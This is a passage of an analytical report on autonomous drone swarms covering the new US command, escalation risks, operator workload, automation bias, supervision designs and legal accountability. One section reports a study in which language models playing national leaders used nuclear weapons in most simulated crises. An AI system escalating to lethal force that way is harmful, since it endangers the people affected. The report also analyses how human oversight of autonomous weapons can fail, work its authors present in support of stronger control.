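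On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a twelfth combatant command, the Autonomous Warfare Command, with a four-star commander and "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, runs the team with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Hegseth wants to connect soldiers with engineers in fast cycles of testing and buying, and to move money and decisions closer to front-line units.

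A memo of 30 November set the dates. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists them:

- by 4 December, guidance to the armed forces and instructions on robotics careers;
- by 31 December, talks with Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a service;
- by 7 January 2027, a nominee for commander;
- by 1 October 2027, an initial operating capability.

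West and Strasiser also wrote that the command's officially approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to "deliver persistent combat power". The first phrase describes a supplier, but the second could also describe a force that fights under its own commander. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report, describes the narrower role of building autonomous systems and providing them to the rest of the military.

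Sources disagree on how much the plan depends on Congress. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute. According to the National Law Review, the president can create one under section 161 of title 10 of the US Code if he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Review's account is more convincing because it cites both the law and a precedent, President Trump's re-establishment of Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special powers over budgets and purchases may need a new law. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authority.

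Money is a firmer constraint. The command's start-up funds are supposed to come from a reconciliation bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). The House's defence policy bill leaves out the $350 billion that the administration hoped to obtain through reconciliation (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

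The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed its own version in June, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. It too would have a four-star commander, along with its own budget line, career fields and power to run operational tests, but its authority to buy equipment would be narrower. In DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026), committee staff said the Replicator programme had bought drones without settling how trained and organised units would reach the commanders who needed them. The new command would centralise that work for a time and later return it to the services. Only the Senate's bill contains the proposal.

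The difficulty is that the command would be responsible for the "operational employment through other combatant commands" of robotic systems. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) objects that this would separate drones from the commanders responsible for the battle. It quotes the retired Air Force general David Deptula, who expects confusion over tasks, targets and priorities, and warns that an enemy would exploit it. The association supports the Air Force, which stands to lose money and control of drones, but that does not make its objection wrong.

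Who commands the drones makes a practical difference to the road order. If the new command only supplies the 240 drones, the brigade commander releases and recalls them. If it also employs them, she may have to request a swarm from an officer outside her chain of command, who could move it to another sector at half past nine. The word "through" suggests that regional commanders would keep control, but Congress could state this explicitly.

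A pure supplier would also have influence, because it would control the software. If an update raised the longest possible permission from ten minutes to sixty, every brigade would receive swarms that could stay armed for longer without contact. Commanders could choose a shorter time, but busy people often accept the default. The supplier should therefore tell users about any change to a limit and should not install one during a mission.

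### Ukraine and China

Ukraine created a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024. It develops tactics and trains people, as the American command would, but it also has brigades and regiments that fight. Ordinary ground brigades have kept their own drone units. New methods spread quickly under this arrangement because the people who develop them also use them.

It also shows what Deptula fears. Some drone units competing for e-Points left quiet sectors exposed. The points caused this rather than the separate branch, and units outside the branch compete for them too. But a drone force with its own measure of success can come to neglect the needs of the officer who holds the ground. An American command that had to prove its worth by "winning the cost exchange", another phrase from its mission, could do the same.

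China has published much less. The People's Liberation Army announced a trial outline for joint operations in 2020 but did not release the text. Its units have a commander and a political commissar, and a Communist Party committee makes the major decisions. That tradition makes it more likely that the decision to release a swarm is reserved for senior levels, but it doesn't show what an operator may do once the swarm is in the air.

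In a paper submitted to United Nations talks in 2018, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it thought a ban should cover. One was that nobody could terminate them once they had started. A swarm with a working stop order would fall outside that description, even if it chose its targets freely. But engineers at the state company CETC claim that its drones can finish a mission with no signal. If they do, a radio recall cannot reach them, and only limits set before launch restrain them.

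### How two swarms could widen a fight

If the enemy in the road order has a swarm as well as tanks and jammers, each side's software may respond to the other's before a person understands what has happened.

Suppose two swarms of 240 drones patrol opposite sides of a ceasefire line. Each may defend itself, and does so by destroying two enemy drones for every one it loses. A gust of wind causes a collision that brings down one drone in the first swarm. The first swarm treats this as an attack and destroys two drones from the second. The second swarm destroys four in reply, the first destroys eight, and so on. If each reply takes ten seconds, 255 drones are gone after 70 seconds.

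The ratio of drones destroyed to drones lost matters more than the speed. If each swarm destroyed one drone for every one it lost, only eight would be gone in the same 70 seconds. If each destroyed one for every two it lost, the exchange would stop after the collision. Neither commander can predict the result from their own rule alone, because it also depends on the enemy's rule, which is secret.

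Losing drones in a collision would not start a war, but an attack on the crew that launched them might. If one swarm is also allowed to attack the other's launch site, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can reach a crew five kilometres behind the line in three minutes. People could be dead about four minutes after the collision. By then, headquarters may have received the first report, but probably not the news that the collision was an accident.

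Writers on autonomous weapons often compare this danger with the American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and regained most of the loss that afternoon. American regulators later reported that high-speed trading programs had passed contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 futures contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. An automatic rule at the exchange then stopped trading in those contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

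The comparison is good in one respect, because no program obviously malfunctioned and testing any of them alone would not have revealed what they did together. It also offers a parallel to deliberate deception, since a British trader later pleaded guilty to placing false orders in that market.

The comparison with automated trading holds less well for remedies. One exchange could pause trading for everyone, but no authority can make two enemies pause. The exchanges also cancelled many of the worst trades afterwards, whereas nobody can restore a destroyed vehicle or a dead crew. In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Drones have to fly to their targets and can attack only once or a few times, while a trading program can act thousands of times a second for as long as it runs.

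Each side can limit escalation on its own. With the cap of three attacks per permission, the two swarms could destroy at most six more drones after the collision before people had to decide whether to continue. The cap works even if only one side has it, because the other side then has fewer losses to retaliate for. But it exposes the side that uses it to a real attack, so a commander who expects one will want to remove it. Political leaders should therefore decide beforehand which responses need their approval, and these should include attacks across a border or on launch crews.

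### What wargames show

No two large swarms are known to have fought, so evidence about such encounters comes mostly from games. The RAND study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) had people play a crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Because this was one exploratory game, it shows that such escalation is plausible but can't be used to estimate how often it would occur.

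In a more recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play heads of government against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. That is alarming, but the models had been given nuclear arsenals. A swarm controller that can only watch a road, attack a vehicle or return to base doesn't have those choices.

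Simulated leaders also may not act as real ones would. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. Payne's result is a good reason not to give language models release authority, but it is poor evidence about how two swarms would behave if their limits were written in ordinary code.

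### Restraint when nobody is aboard

Leaders may also find it easier to hold back from retaliating when the aircraft they lose has no crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off. He said the strikes would have killed an estimated 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He would have found it much harder to call them off if a pilot had died.

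Lin-Greenberg (2022) found the same pattern in the games run for *Wargame of Drones*. Players who lost a drone responded with less force than players who lost a crewed aircraft. The crisis was otherwise the same, so this is stronger evidence than a single famous case.

But because drones are expendable, they may also cause more incidents. A government that would hesitate to send a pilot along a disputed border may send a drone every day, and its opponent may be readier to shoot it down. Suppose drones make clashes four times as frequent, but leaders' greater restraint makes each clash only a third as likely to escalate. The total risk of escalation would then be a third higher.

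The argument also assumes that leaders have time to choose restraint. Trump had hours to reconsider in 2019, and people controlled both the missile and the planned reply. The two swarms on the ceasefire line would have finished most of their exchange before anyone could call a president. The argument also applies only to the side that loses the drones. The road-order swarm attacks vehicles with soldiers inside, so the brigade could lose all 240 aircraft without a death while enemy crews were killed, and the enemy's leaders would decide how to respond to those deaths.

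## How many drones a person can supervise

The limits on the road order require a person to approve each attack and to be able to stop any of the 240 drones. These limits protect people only if that person has time to look at what they are approving. Fan-out is the engineering term for the number of robots one person can supervise without neglecting any of them for too long. A simple formula gives a first estimate.

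### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich start from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring performance back to that level.

> fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly usefully for 5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention. During those 5 minutes its supervisor can attend to ten other drones for 30 seconds each, so she can handle 11 in all.

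In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used the same idea to work out how much of a person's time a robot leaves free for other robots. In an earlier test by Crandall, which Olsen and Goodrich describe, people doing mental arithmetic while driving a robot completed many more problems when the robot's controls were more autonomous.

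Researchers can measure fan-out directly by adding robots until the results stop improving, or by giving a person more robots than she can use and counting how many are working at any moment. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculate the interaction time from the measured fan-out, because nobody can directly time how long a person spends thinking about a robot.

Fan-out can be high even when the drones perform poorly. Olsen and Goodrich point out that designers can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down. A drone at half speed needs instructions half as often but covers half as much ground. A robot can also appear to make progress while it heads into a dead end. In the road order, a drone that filmed the wrong road all morning would seem to need no attention.

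### Waiting and misplaced trust

The formula assumes that the supervisor helps each drone as soon as it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) corrected this in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* by adding the time a drone spends waiting. A drone may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

> fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

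The fan-out in the example drops from 11 to 6 if each drone waits an average of 30 seconds, and to 4 if the average wait is a minute.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction with a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including the waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mainly because people lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated version, where people needed to step in only for exceptions, it reduced predicted capacity by 36 percent. Automation shortens the queue, but people who have little to do get bored and notice problems late.

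They also cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The supervisor with 11 drones is busy all the time. If she keeps to 70 percent, she can handle seven, even with no waiting.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate what people achieve. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. Suppose the drones can manage alone for 5 minutes, but the supervisor trusts them for only 2. She returns to each one early and can handle 5 drones instead of 11. If she trusts them for 10 minutes, she will take on 21, but each will work properly less than half the time. At any moment, about ten will be working and another ten will need help without her knowing it.

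### Commanding groups

These limits apply to drones that each need their own instructions. If the swarm divides the work itself, the supervisor can give one order to a whole group, and the formula applies to groups instead of drones. The road order has 12 sections with about 20 drones assigned to each. If each group can run for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 21 groups. Twelve groups would keep her busy 57 percent of the time. Doubling the drones in each group would not add to her work as long as the software could handle them.

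Sautenkov and colleagues saw the same effect in their simulated searches, where the operator typed one sentence whether one drone flew or five. Sending more commands can even hurt performance, because a flock needs time to settle after each one.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested group command with real vehicles in a programme called OFFSET. In its final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of a mock town. He chose tactics such as surveying a building, or triggered parts of a prepared plan, and a central program usually picked the vehicles for each task. In an account from Oregon State University, the researcher Julie Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play.

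Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* In the main shifts, the swarm had 81 to 93 real ground and air vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room, and an algorithm estimated his workload every five seconds. Overload made up 3.2 percent of the 12,181 usable estimates, or about 32 minutes in 17 hours.

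This is good evidence that a trained person can direct a large swarm by choosing tactics, but weaker evidence that ordinary soldiers could, because the study had only two commanders and both had helped build the system. The algorithm also couldn't measure their visual workload, because an eye tracker would not fit under the headset. The researchers instead used an average from a model of a different job. Visual workload is the most important part of the total for a supervisor whose main task is to look at pictures.

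The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for safety in the field and looked after the vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another paper from the OFFSET programme, describes five roles around a single swarm: a commander, an operator, an engineer who monitors the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander there plans the mission but does not directly command the swarm, and a count of drones per operator leaves out most of these people.

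The two Fort Campbell commanders were asked afterwards when the work had become too much. One said he felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them himself. The software had been mixing real drones with simulated ones, and a wrong choice could have endangered the safety crew. Once he had to think about drones individually, the limit on how many one person can supervise applied again. He was also overloaded when the vehicles' position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and he described giving orders then as "flying blind".

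Above all, the exercise did not test whether a person could recognise a target. Printed tags, which the cameras could read easily, stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real image recognition would make more mistakes and might increase the workload. In earlier exercises, they found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. The brigade would have to solve these problems before anyone could approve attacks from a picture.

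### When the number of drones changes

A swarm in battle loses drones and regains them, so its supervisor's workload changes without warning. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip. Viewers had to name its colour and then rate their workload from 1 to 7.

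When a clip had slightly fewer drones than the one before, people tended to rate their workload the same as or higher than when the number had not changed, seemingly because the effort of the busier clip carried over. Small increases had the opposite effect. When the number changed by eight, these differences in workload ratings largely disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

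Hunt and colleagues suggest increasing people's workload in small steps, and using large changes to clear the effort left over from a busier period. For the road order, this would mean taking a whole group of drones from a tired supervisor at once instead of one drone at a time. It is more dangerous when jamming stops and 60 drones reappear on her screen together, so the display could bring them back a group at a time.

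The results are modest, and software could usually do the tested task better because it can detect a missing drone automatically. Deciding whether a vehicle is a tank or a tractor takes longer, and mistakes have worse consequences.

### Approving attacks one at a time

Commanding drones in groups saves time because the supervisor doesn't have to attend to each one. If she has to approve each attack, she must check every vehicle the swarm flags as a target, so her workload depends on how many it flags.

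In good conditions, the road-order software flags 46 vehicles, eight of them civilian. If a supervisor needs 45 seconds per vehicle to study the pictures, check for people nearby and decide, all 46 would take 34.5 minutes. Over six hours, that is less than 10 percent of one supervisor's time.

But armour often arrives together. If all 46 flags come within ten minutes, they create 34.5 minutes of work, so the brigade needs at least four supervisors. Four would be busy 86 percent of the time, and staying below 70 percent takes five. Under deception, when the software flags 72 vehicles, the work rises to 54 minutes and the brigade needs eight supervisors to stay below 70 percent.

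This calculation does not depend on the number of drones, so sending 120 instead of 240 would not reduce the number of supervisors needed if the smaller swarm flagged the same vehicles. A planner who staffs the mission for the average hour will assign one supervisor, who will be nearly idle for most of the morning and then face 46 decisions at once. The supervisor could keep up by spending 13 seconds on each, but would be doing little more than agreeing with the software.

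### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor fully reliable instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of events. Those with it caught only 59 percent of the events it failed to report. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, these students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

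If the road-order supervisors did as badly, they would approve attacks on about five of the eight wrongly flagged civilian vehicles. Trained soldiers who know that lives depend on them might do better, but they would also be more tired and have less time.

In a much larger experiment, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to military operators. If it does, a short course on how the recogniser works could make operators trust it more.

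Better training would show operators the recogniser's mistakes. With the swarm's weapons locked, instructors could mix pictures of tractors and ambulances in with the targets it flags and record how many each supervisor rejects. A supervisor who approves ten out of twenty tractors as targets does not provide a safeguard, even if she works quickly.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft while people were supervising the batteries. The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software classifies the objects its radar detects, and its crew can either approve each launch or let the system fire automatically.

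The first, on 23 March, was the British Tornado returning to base. The software had classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. British investigators concluded that the signal identifying the aircraft as friendly had probably failed, and that the software's definition of such missiles was too broad. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider information that other units had. They had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

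Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to later accounts, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, expecting to decide afterwards whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Both crews had the authority to prevent the launch, but they supervised in name only. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little information with which to check the software's classification, and the other crew did not understand what their order would set off. A road-order supervisor who saw only a red box marked "armour, 97 percent" would be in much the same position as the first crew. She needs the camera pictures, preferably from two angles, and information that does not come from the recogniser,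 such as a scout's report.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties within reach of the Patriots, while the batteries had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a small error rate was dangerous. The board found that procedures suited to heavy missile attacks had left operators with too little control when attacks were rare.

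### Four designs for supervision

For the road order, the table compares four of the ways designers can divide the decision to attack between a supervisor and the software.

| Design | What the supervisor can know | What she can stop | If she does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | What the cameras show of that vehicle and its surroundings | Each attack before it starts | No attack |
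| Approval by group | The general nature of a column, and details of the vehicles she checks | An attack on the whole column or on vehicles she excludes | No attack |
| Time-limited veto | Whatever she can learn before the countdown ends | Attacks she reaches in time | The attack goes ahead |
| Limits set beforehand, with alerts | What the software reports as unusual | Further attacks, once she knows that something is wrong | The swarm continues within its limits |

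Approving each attack gives her the best chance of catching a wrongly flagged target. It is also the slowest design, and it works only if she can see a usable picture. When she falls behind, the swarm holds its fire, so overwork leaves the brigade somewhat less protected but does not put the villagers in more danger.

Group approval suits a column that people have already identified by other means, such as scouts following it from an enemy depot. It is much riskier if the recogniser alone has decided which vehicles belong together. If a column of ten vehicles includes one civilian lorry and the supervisor checks three at random, she will miss the lorry 70 percent of the time. Her approval should therefore cover only the vehicles in the column when she gave it, and should lapse if others join.

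With a time-limited veto, the software announces an attack and carries it out unless the supervisor objects before a countdown ends. If 46 flags arrive in ten minutes, one supervisor can judge 13. The other 33 attacks go ahead without review, and about six of their targets are likely to be civilian vehicles. If the countdown lasts only 20 seconds, she can't finish judging even one. Jamming would remove the veto entirely unless the drones cancelled an attack whenever they lost the link.

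This design makes sense where failing to act is more dangerous than acting by mistake, such as when missiles are approaching a ship in an area without civilian traffic. It makes less sense on the road, where a mistaken attack cannot be undone but a missed tank still has to get past the brigade's other defences.

Under limits with alerts, the swarm acts alone inside set boundaries and alerts the supervisor to exceptions. This lets one person oversee a very large swarm, but software determines which exceptions reach the supervisor. In the search-and-rescue system by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, a language model lists the decisions that need a person, such as approving a flight into prohibited airspace. If it lists none, the system skips the step of asking a person. If a recogniser misidentified a tractor on the road with high confidence, it would raise no alert, and the supervisor would learn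 of the mistake only after the attack.

One mission can use more than one of these designs. For the road order, supervisors can rely on alerts for flying, battery changes and gaps in the watch, because mistakes there are usually recoverable. A person has to approve the use of force for each vehicle separately. If flags arrive faster than the supervisors can judge them, the software can put the vehicles nearest the bridge first and show the commander how long the queue is.

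### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats have argued since 2013 that weapons should remain under "meaningful human control". The phrase was popular partly because it was vague. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions to make it more precise.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. A swarm fails this condition if it attacks a surrendering tank crew because nobody listed a white sheet among its exceptions, even if a person launched it properly.

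The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A supervisor who approves a flag every 13 seconds doesn't meet the condition, because she doesn't know enough about each attack. Someone else might, such as a commander who set tight limits and understood how often the recogniser fails.

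Neither condition requires a person to press a button for every attack. By this standard, a well-understood system operating within narrow limits could be under better control than the Patriots were, even though they had crews at their consoles.

The conditions are hard to turn into a test. The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count when the commander wants the road closed and the villagers want to leave. The tracing condition could be too easy to satisfy if it only required that an engineer understood the software years earlier. The commander needs to understand the software herself, because only she knows who is on the road that morning.

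Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, makes a similar case about drone swarms in disaster response. He argues that a human in the loop is not enough, because people must also be able to understand, contest and answer for what the system does. His most useful point is that organisations weaken such principles as they apply them. A demand for human control becomes a procedure, and then a prompt on a screen. The operator stays formally responsible but may have no practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

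Longo bases this on a review of philosophical and social research, not an experiment, but the road order shows how it could happen. The rule that "a person approves each attack" could be reduced to an "approve" button, which the supervisor clicks 46 times, once for each flag. To prevent this, the brigade would have to make refusing as easy as approving, give supervisors enough time and never penalise them for a low approval rate.

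Hepworth and colleagues note that diplomats in the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons have also moved from the original phrase to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording allows for different designs at sea and on a village road but leaves governments to decide what is appropriate in each place.

### Does approval take too long?

Many officers object that an army waiting for approvals will lose to one that doesn't wait. Hepworth and colleagues criticise meaningful human control partly for that reason.

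The objection is strong when only one supervisor is on duty. Suppose 46 flagged vehicles enter the road over ten minutes and she judges them in order. She would decide on the last one more than 24 minutes after it entered, but a vehicle needs only about 18 minutes to reach the bridge. About 13 vehicles would get there before she decided on them.

With five supervisors, the delay nearly disappears, and the brigade would still need far fewer people than the 240 pilots it would take to fly the drones by hand. On this road, the objection is mostly about staffing and equipment. A judgement takes 45 seconds and the drive takes 18 minutes, so enough supervisors with a working link would have time to decide.

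More supervisors would not help if jamming blocked their messages, or if the swarm had only seconds to defend itself against another swarm. The commander would then have to rely on the limits she set beforehand.

The objection also leaves out the risk of acting too quickly. The Patriot crew fired quickly at the Tornado, as their training required, and killed two allied airmen. The British investigators thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

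A commander who can spare only two supervisors can still require human approval for every attack, as long as she plans for the number of vehicles they can judge. If they spend 70 percent of their time judging vehicles, they can get through about 18 in ten minutes. If more arrive, the anti-tank crews at the bridge will have to stop the rest.

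## What the law requires and who answers for a swarm

The law of war binds the brigade commander the same way whether she closes the road with artillery, anti-tank crews or drones. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 member states. The United States, Israel and Türkiye never joined, but the American government accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds every state.

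### The duties in an attack

The table sets out the five duties that matter most for a swarm.

| Duty | What it requires | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives, and treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | Attack tanks and leave tractors alone |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | Spare a tank that has stopped beside a full minibus |
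| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify targets, choose means that reduce harm to civilians, and warn them where circumstances permit | Look from a second angle and ask the scouts |
| Suspension | Stop an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive | Lock the weapons when a crowd surrounds the target |
| Legal review | Before adopting a new weapon, determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances | Have lawyers examine the swarm and its limits together |

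None of these duties has a numerical threshold. The Protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, but it sets no error rate at which a target recogniser becomes such a weapon. In good conditions, eight of the 46 vehicles that the road-order software flags are civilian. Lawyers could argue about whether that rate is acceptable, since human gunners make mistakes too. Under deception, 40 of the 72 flagged vehicles are civilian, and a force that let software attack them without checking them first could hardly claim to be aiming at military objectives.

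A legal review must consider the limits on a swarm's use, because the same swarm might be lawful against warships on the open sea and unlawful over a road. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. States have no duty to publish their reviews, so outsiders seldom learn what the lawyers assumed about civilians or jamming.

### One attack or dozens

Most of these duties apply to "an attack", which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". That definition is clear enough when a pilot drops one bomb, but it doesn't settle how many attacks take place when 240 drones use force dozens of times over six hours.

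Suppose the commander expects 38 strikes on armoured vehicles to kill four bystanders in all. At dawn she decides that four deaths would not be excessive compared with the advantage of getting a brigade across a river. If the whole mission is one attack, her judgement may cover everything the swarm does until noon. This reading has some support. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that military advantage means the advantage from an attack "considered as a whole", and several other states made similar declarations. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, also refers to "overall" advantage.

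The mission reading works badly when the morning doesn't go to plan. If the brigade finishes crossing at ten, with about 13 of the 38 strikes still to come, destroying enemy tanks remains useful but no longer provides the advantage that justified the four deaths. The worst strikes are also hard to see in an average. If a strike on one tank kills twelve people in a minibus, the mission's total rises to 16 deaths in 38 strikes, which still sounds moderate as an average of about 0.4 per strike.

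On the other reading, each engagement is an attack and somebody must judge each one. The Protocol supports this reading by forbidding a force to bombard clearly separate military objectives in a town, village or similar concentration of civilians as if they were a single target. A single order covering tanks spread along 12 kilometres of road, with two villages beside it, doesn't make those tanks one target.

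A strict engagement reading, though, undervalues the commander's reasons for attacking. Destroying the first of ten tanks achieves little if the other nine reach the bridge. If she weighed each strike separately, she might conclude that none was worth any risk to civilians, even though stopping all ten would save the bridge.

No court appears to have settled whether a swarm's attack should be judged as a whole or engagement by engagement. The most defensible answer is to measure military advantage across the mission but carry out the checks at each engagement. The commander may value a tank by what its destruction contributes to the mission, but a person still verifies that it is a tank and weighs the danger to anyone near it. The duty to suspend an attack continues after launch, which supports checking each engagement.

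A force can't escape the duty by switching off its screens, because the Protocol also requires constant care to spare civilians. This answers a defender of the mission reading, who might argue that the duty applies only when a problem "becomes apparent" and that nothing becomes apparent to a commander who isn't watching. Jamming is a harder case because it can stop a commander from recalling the swarm. A gunner can't recall a shell either, but it usually lands within a minute or two, before much can change. A jammed swarm with permission to attack until noon could be beyond recall for hours. Ten-minute permissions bring that time closer to a shell's flight time and give people 36 occasions in six hours to reconsider.

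Separate approvals satisfy the engagement reading only if the person approving has time to judge. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) cites Israel's Lavender software, which generated tens of thousands of possible human targets in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each, and the error rate was reportedly around 10 percent. Israel's military has disputed accounts of how it used the software.

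### Who answers for a mistaken strike

Suppose a drone destroys a tractor towing a covered trailer, killing five people. Recognition software had identified the tractor as an armoured carrier, and the operator had approved the strike after 13 seconds. The legal starting point is that the law of war places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines", according to an earlier summary by the chair of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, quoted in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*.

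The operator has probably not committed a war crime under the Rome Statute. The crime of attacking civilians requires him to have meant to attack them, and he believed he was attacking a military vehicle. An honest mistake like this rules out intent, even if a more careful person wouldn't have made it. The Yugoslavia tribunal went further in the 2003 trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, and accepted recklessness, though not negligence, as enough for the same crime. National law can also punish carelessness. An American operator could be charged with negligent dereliction of duty or, in a bad enough case, involuntary manslaughter.

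In practice, such mistakes often end in lesser penalties. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a building held by the Taliban. Forty-two people died. The US military disciplined sixteen of its members but brought no criminal charges, saying the attack was unintentional and therefore not a war crime. People made every decision in that attack, so the absence of a criminal conviction after a swarm attack wouldn't by itself prove that autonomy had made the law fail.

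The commander's position depends on what she knew and how much she left to the software. If she had let the swarm attack without approvals, arithmetic would count against her. A 2 percent chance of error on one vehicle is a risk, but the chance of at least one wrong flag among 400 civilian vehicles is

> 1 − 0.98⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97 percent

if the errors are independent. The Rome Statute treats a person as intending a consequence if she is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could argue that she knew civilians would come under attack. Her lawyer would answer that she aimed at no civilian, and that knowing an error rate differs from directing an attack at a particular family. It's an open question, and it becomes more pressing as swarms make more decisions.

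The officials who approved the weapon had a less direct role in the attack on the tractor. To convict them as accomplices under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that they helped for the purpose of making the crime easier. Officials who signed a flawed test report did not have that purpose. If they concealed trials in which half the flags were wrong, national laws on misconduct in office might apply. More often, they would lose their posts or face hard questioning at a hearing.

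A developer who made an honest mistake is equally unlikely to face a criminal court, and the International Criminal Court can't try companies. Civil claims are difficult too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. Under the last condition, a company could lose this protection if it knew that its swarm's recogniser misidentified loaded trailers and didn't tell the government.

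The state is the easiest to hold responsible, because international law attributes the acts of its armed forces to it and does not generally require proof of a guilty mind. Under Additional Protocol I, a state that violates the rules must pay compensation "if the case demands". Somebody still has to establish a violation, and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake counts as one. States often pay without admitting a violation. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

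### Why software is not plainly a subordinate

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that they neither ordered nor took part in. This is command responsibility, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable if all of these conditions hold:

- forces under her effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
- she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so;
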